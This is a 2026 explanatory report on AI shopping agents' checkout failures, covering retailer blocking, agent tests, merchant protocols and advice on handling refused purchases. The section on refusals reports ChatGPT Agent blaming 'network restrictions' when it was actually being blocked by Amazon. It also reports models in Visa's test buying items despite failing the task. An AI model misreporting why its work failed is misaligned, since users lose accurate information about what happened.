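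Muse, Meta's agent, failed to buy windshield wipers from AutoZone. It waited 17 hours and then suggested that the user order them from Amazon, which blocks Muse. 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in The Next Web, reports the failure without giving a cause.

The same summary describes Human Forward's test of 200 websites. About half of the large retailers and popular brands didn't let AI assistants complete a purchase. eBay and Kohl's are among the companies that restrict agents, so that share probably includes many deliberate refusals and doesn't measure how often sites block agents by accident.

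Agents completed only 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide over the Thanksgiving weekend, worth 0.2% of the total value, according to 凤凰网. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025.

These low volumes don't mean that many purchases failed, because most people may not have tried. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Volume still matters to merchants' decisions. If agents place 0.4% of a shop's orders, their share is far below the 2.6% at which the shoe shop in the earlier example would start accepting automated orders.

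### Tests of shopping agents and checkouts

Visa gave 15 shopping tasks to 22 models from 12 AI labs to test how well they choose products, and 42.8% of the runs failed. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still decided to buy something, and some of those products didn't meet the user's requirements. In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, Roberts (2026) reported that Gemini and Muse agents scored highest.

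The test stopped before payment, so it doesn't show how often a merchant would have refused the order. Visa also has a commercial interest in the subject because it earns money from card payments and is building safeguards for agents.

In Shopify's tests, reported in *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026), agents using ordinary browser automation completed 56 of 60 checkout attempts (93%). These agents worked out what to click from screenshots and the page's code. Agents using Shopify's own checkout tools completed all 60 attempts, took 10.3 seconds instead of 27.4 and cost 58% less.

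The difference in reliability could be due to chance. If both methods were equally reliable, all four failures would occur with browser automation about 6% of the time. Sixty successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%. Shopify wants agents to use its tools. Its checkout may also differ from a retailer's custom one, so the benchmark doesn't show how reliably agents can complete purchases there.

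The software-testing company QAwerk has tested more than 300 client projects, according to Search Engine Journal's *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn’t The Hard Part*, but the article gives neither a sample of agent purchases nor a measured completion rate. When the journalist asked for an example, QAwerk's founder, Konstantin Klyagin, said he hadn't seen a verified case in which an agent made a client's live checkout fail.

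Agents may still fail to complete their purchases. A filter can keep them away from a checkout that works, and QAwerk's clients may have received few agent orders. Klyagin's answer is more credible because QAwerk sells testing and would benefit if retailers worried about their checkouts.

Klyagin described a fault that could stop an agent. In a sales funnel called Pridefit, two components kept separate copies of the same plan data, with slightly different prices. A person might not notice or might refresh the page, but an agent that chose a plan from one copy could get stuck when the checkout compared that plan with the other copy.

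Another testing company, QA.tech, had its agents look for problems at 72 European online stores in the week before Black Friday 2026. QA.tech's *How do you automate e-commerce testing with AI?* reports that 33 of the stores had at least one confirmed bug. Its *How do you test a checkout flow with AI?* reports that nine stores had a confirmed fault in how the checkout validated information, such as rejecting a UK mobile number typed with a space.

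The 12.5% figure (nine in 72) is a share of stores, not of purchases. An agent might get past the phone number problem by removing the space. A person could also run into this problem. QA.tech sells the kind of testing that found these bugs.

Two press tests of ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, also had mixed results. The agent handled PetSmart's multi-step checkout without trouble but got only error pages at Amazon, according to TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*. Retail Week's *ChatGPT shopping agent falters on half of UK’s big four grocers* reported technical difficulties at two of the four largest British supermarkets. Neither test involved ChatGPT Wallet, and they covered too few shops to establish a success rate.

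### How small failures add up

A purchase has to pass every stage, so its overall chance of success is lower than its chance of passing any single stage. The probabilities below are invented. Each is the chance that a purchase passes a stage once it has reached it.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Purchases left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Site access | 0.90 | 90.0 |
| Completing the checkout page | 0.95 | 85.5 |
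| The merchant's fraud check | 0.95 | 81.2 |
| The issuer's approval | 0.95 | 77.2 |
| No later cancellation | 0.98 | 75.6 |

The chance of completing all five stages is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 75.6%. Nearly a quarter of purchases therefore fail, even though each stage succeeds at least 90% of the time. To complete 95% of purchases, an agent would need about a 99% chance of success at each stage.

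If a user sends a dot to buy one item from each of three unrelated shops, the chance that all three purchases succeed is 0.756³, or 43%. This assumes that a failure at one shop doesn't make a failure at another more likely.

Orders from the same shop tend to succeed or fail together, because a firewall that stops the first will probably stop the next two. In the extreme case, where the shop's settings alone decide the outcome, all three orders succeed 75.6% of the time and all three fail otherwise. Users who return to shops that have already accepted their dot should therefore do better than 43%.

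Site access makes the largest difference in this example. Removing every access failure would raise the completion rate to 84.0%, while removing every refusal by the merchant's fraud check would raise it to 79.6%. If only half of the shops admitted the agent, as in Human Forward's test of large retailers and brands, the rate would fall to 42%.

Measured numbers can't yet replace the invented ones. The census of merchants' home pages (81% readable by at least one automated visitor) and Shopify's test of browser automation (93% completed) used different agents at different shops, and comparable figures for fraud checks and issuers' decisions don't seem to exist.

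The example also counts delivering the wrong shoes as a success. A useful completion rate must reflect whether the user got what they asked for, which is the part Visa tested.

### Why OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout

OpenAI's previous attempt at shopping, Instant Checkout, avoided merchants' public pages. It launched on 29 September 2025 and let US users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Merchants paid a fee on each completed purchase, and an order could contain only one item.

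Few merchants had joined by the time OpenAI withdrew it in March 2026. Crazy Egg's *We Tested 120+ AI Shopping Prompts* reports that about 12 Shopify merchants had joined. Qikify, which sells software to online shops, cites a report in The Information that 30 merchants went live. The counts may be compatible, since Crazy Egg's covers only Shopify.

OpenAI gave a brief reason. A spokesperson said that Instant Checkout was moving to apps, "where purchases can occur more seamlessly", according to Nuvei, a payments company. Outside observers were more specific:

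- Product data was unreliable. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* mentions out-of-stock items and exclusive products that sellers never intended for this channel.
- Shoppers preferred to buy elsewhere. Walmart offered 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, and its conversion rate was about a third of the rate on its own website, Crazy Egg reports. In a survey by Forrester in March 2026, regular users of AI answer engines in the US, the UK and Canada used them least for completing a purchase.
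- The checkout lacked basic features. Qikify lists the limit of one item and the lack of discount codes.

Keeping prices, stock and product variants accurate in another company's system takes merchants more work than accepting payment, which was probably not their main obstacle. OpenAI had said that merchants already using Stripe could accept agent payments with as little as one line of code. TechRound reports that Leigh McKenzie, director of online visibility at Semrush, blamed slow progress in agent shopping on infrastructure and trust, because customers prefer checkouts they already know.

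Aaron McPherson of AFM Consulting, quoted in American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, expected agents to become good enough at using web pages designed for people that AI companies wouldn't need their own integrations. OpenAI took this approach next with ChatGPT Wallet, so it can reach far more shops than Instant Checkout did, and the dot reads prices and stock on the shop's own site.

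The wallet launched in mid-November, which may slow any improvement. Richard Crone of Crone Consulting told American Banker that most retailers don't add new shopping technology in the second half of the year, as the holidays approach. Some shops may not adjust to the wallet until 2027.

### Routes that merchants build for agents

A merchant can give agents a more reliable way to order than its public pages by supporting the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). OpenAI and Stripe developed ACP for Instant Checkout, and the protocol still exists although that product has ended. ACP orders go straight to the merchant's systems, so the agent doesn't have to load a product page or find the delivery menu.

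Merchants can also report current availability during checkout. Stripe's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* gives the example of a sneaker in 14 color combinations, each available in different sizes. If a size 10 is sold out, the agent learns this before it tries to pay. After the sale, the merchant sends updates when a refund or chargeback changes the order's status, according to OpenAI's guide for merchants.

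Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for finding products, buying them and managing orders afterwards. An AI system can present the product, but the purchase typically happens in the merchant's own checkout, according to The Keyword. This means the AI company doesn't have to handle payment, tax or stock. If customers complete the purchase themselves, the merchant has no reason to mistake them for bots.

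Shopify's checkout tools use WebMCP, a method in which the shop's page gives the agent a list of actions, with a description of each and the format of the information that action needs. The agent can change the shipping option by calling the right tool instead of looking for a menu in a screenshot. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, explains that agents can also change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order.

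Shopify introduced the checkout tools in all its stores on 28 September 2026. Merchants didn't have to set anything up, and the documentation described no way to turn the tools off. This gave Shopify the wide coverage that Instant Checkout never achieved, although some merchants may not have wanted the tools.

Shopify also supports agents that prepare an order outside the shop's website. Its Shop MCP service can search a catalog of more than a billion products and lets the buyer approve the checkout without signing in, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

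| Route | Failures it can remove | Failures that can remain | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages | None | Any of the five stages | Almost any online shop that admits agents |
| ACP | Blocked pages, mistakes in forms, many stock errors | Fraud declines, issuer declines, later cancellations | Merchants that have connected their systems |
| UCP | Some errors in finding products; blocked agents too, if the customer completes the checkout | Fraud declines, issuer declines, later cancellations | Merchants and platforms that support it |
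| Shopify's checkout tools | Mistakes in forms | Blocked pages, fraud declines, issuer declines, later cancellations | Shopify stores, for agents that support WebMCP |

With the invented probabilities, checkout tools that never failed would raise the completion rate from 75.6% to 79.6%. ACP could raise it to 88.4% if it removed every site access and checkout failure. The 88.4% figure is optimistic because Klyagin warns that rate limits and bot detection can also stop rapid requests to a merchant's systems.

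An agent could use a merchant's special route for agents, such as ACP, where one exists and public pages elsewhere. If 30% of a user's purchases went through ACP, with a success rate of 88.4%, and the rest went through public pages, with a success rate of 75.6%, about 79% of all purchases would succeed. Most of the failures would come from shops that had built nothing for agents.

Dots might already be able to use Shopify's tools. Shopify says WebMCP can work in a cloud browser, and *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was adding WebMCP to live products. It isn't clear whether those products include dots, or how the tools would handle the wallet's payment token.

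None of these routes can correct a merchant's bad data. Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, argues that a message can follow a protocol and still contain an old price. Sfiris built software that rechecks an order's conditions just before the order proceeds. In seven simulated cases, the software allowed an action, then stopped it when the price, stock or another condition changed. The tests used invented data, so they show that the method can work but not how many real purchases it would save.

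### What an agent should do after a refusal

An agent that reacts badly to a failure can buy the same shoes twice or make the user look like a card thief. Four steps would reduce those risks:

1. Check whether the order went through. A shop may have accepted the order just before its page stopped responding. Klyagin warns that some systems treat a repeated request as a second order. The dot should look for an order number or an entry in the customer's order history, and ask the user to check their email if it can't find one. A charge notification isn't proof, because the shop may still decline the order.
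2. Report where the purchase stopped and why. The user can call the issuer about a declined card, but that won't help with a blocked web page. If the shop gave no reason, the dot should tell the user so instead of guessing.
3. Avoid repeated attempts. Several tries with new tokens or different cards can resemble card testing. If the dot is sure that no order exists and the fault was temporary, one more attempt may be reasonable. It shouldn't disguise itself to get around a block.
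4. Hand the page to the user. A person can solve a puzzle or answer a question that stopped the dot, and the dot can keep the basket ready.

Agents don't always report correctly why a purchase failed. When ChatGPT Agent failed at Amazon, it reported "network restrictions", but TechRadar attributed the error pages to Amazon not wanting agents on its site. A user who believed the agent's explanation might have tried again later.

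How the dot hands over the page could also affect whether the purchase goes through. If the user takes control of the cloud browser, the shop still receives requests from a data center. Opening the product page on the user's own phone gives the shop a familiar device and IP address, although the user may have to fill the basket again.

Speed matters too, because a sale may end or the last pair may sell out. Muse's user waited 17 hours for a suggestion that would have been more useful on the first day. Shopify's tools can help by alerting the agent when the buyer has to take the next step.

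### What merchants should measure

Agents' failures barely show in a merchant's overall figures, so the merchant needs to count verified agents, unverified automation and people separately at each stage of a purchase.

| Stage | What to count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Site access | Visits that the site allows, challenges and blocks | Many agents visit only to compare prices |
| Checkout | Checkouts opened and orders submitted | People often abandon a basket by choice |
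| Fraud check | Orders accepted, reviewed and declined | A decline doesn't prove that the order was fraudulent |
| Issuer's decision | Approvals, and declines by reason | Some declines have nothing to do with fraud |
| After the order | Cancellations, refunds and disputes | Disputes can arrive weeks later |

Merchants should count fraud and false declines separately, because reducing one can increase the other. Suppose verified agents place 100 orders at the shoe shop, which accepts 80 and declines 20. One accepted order is fraudulent, and 19 of the declined orders are good. The fraud rate among accepted orders is 1.25%, so a report that included only fraud would make the results look good, even though the shop declined 19 of the 98 good orders, or 19.4%.

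A shop with few agent orders can't measure these rates precisely. To estimate a 95% pass rate to within about two percentage points, it would need roughly 460 attempts. If agents place 0.4% of its orders, that would take about 115,000 orders in total. A large retailer could reach that number quickly, but a small shop would have to rely on its payment provider's combined figures.

A small shop can still test itself. An employee with access to the wallet could send a dot to buy something every week and note where the purchase stops. Search Engine Journal also lists three checks that Klyagin recommends:

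- Send many requests to the checkout in quick succession, as agents might.
- Compare the product data that software reads with the data the checkout uses.
- Confirm that refunds and returns work on the first attempt.

The first and third checks matter most to merchants that connect agents directly to their systems. A shop that only expects dots on its public pages would learn more from the weekly purchase.

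### What changes when users delegate purchases

Steele reported that OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases within preset limits. This would remove the user's check before each payment. Visa's test suggests that check may be important, since in about 23% of runs the model decided to buy something despite failing the task.

A user who reviews the basket might notice some of those mistakes before paying, but a user who delegates the purchase might not discover them until the parcel arrives.

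The cost of such a mistake could depend on the shop and the card. Best Buy's terms say it isn't responsible for errors by digital agents, while American Express plans to protect customers from incorrect charges on eligible purchases by registered agents, according to 凤凰网.

Refusals would also be harder to resolve for delegated purchases. Today, when a purchase is refused, the user has just approved it and probably still has their phone in hand. A delegated purchase might fail overnight, when nobody is available to answer an issuer's question or take over the page. The dot would then have to wait, try another permitted shop or give up, and the user's instructions should specify which.

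Spending limits need to include orders whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the user allows $100 for shoes, and the shop's page stops responding after the dot submits a $90 order. The dot should count the $90 as spent until it confirms that the order failed. If it buys another $90 pair elsewhere before then, the user could pay $180.

The dot would also have to check the conditions again just before buying. A user might authorize a purchase on Monday, and by the time the dot makes it on Friday, the price, delivery date or return policy may have changed. The new terms may still be within the spending limit but no longer suit the user.

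Delegation makes reliability more important because users may hand over many purchases at once. If each purchase has a 75.6% chance of success, ten independent purchases would all succeed only 6% of the time, and on average two or three would fail. For a 90% chance that all ten succeed, each would need a success rate of about 99%.

Limiting the user's dot to fewer shops could make purchases more reliable. Fortune reported that Visa planned lists of approved merchants, which could protect users from fraudulent sellers. If a list included only shops that had already accepted the dot, it would also prevent many access failures. The user would have less choice, though, and the dot might miss a better price elsewhere.
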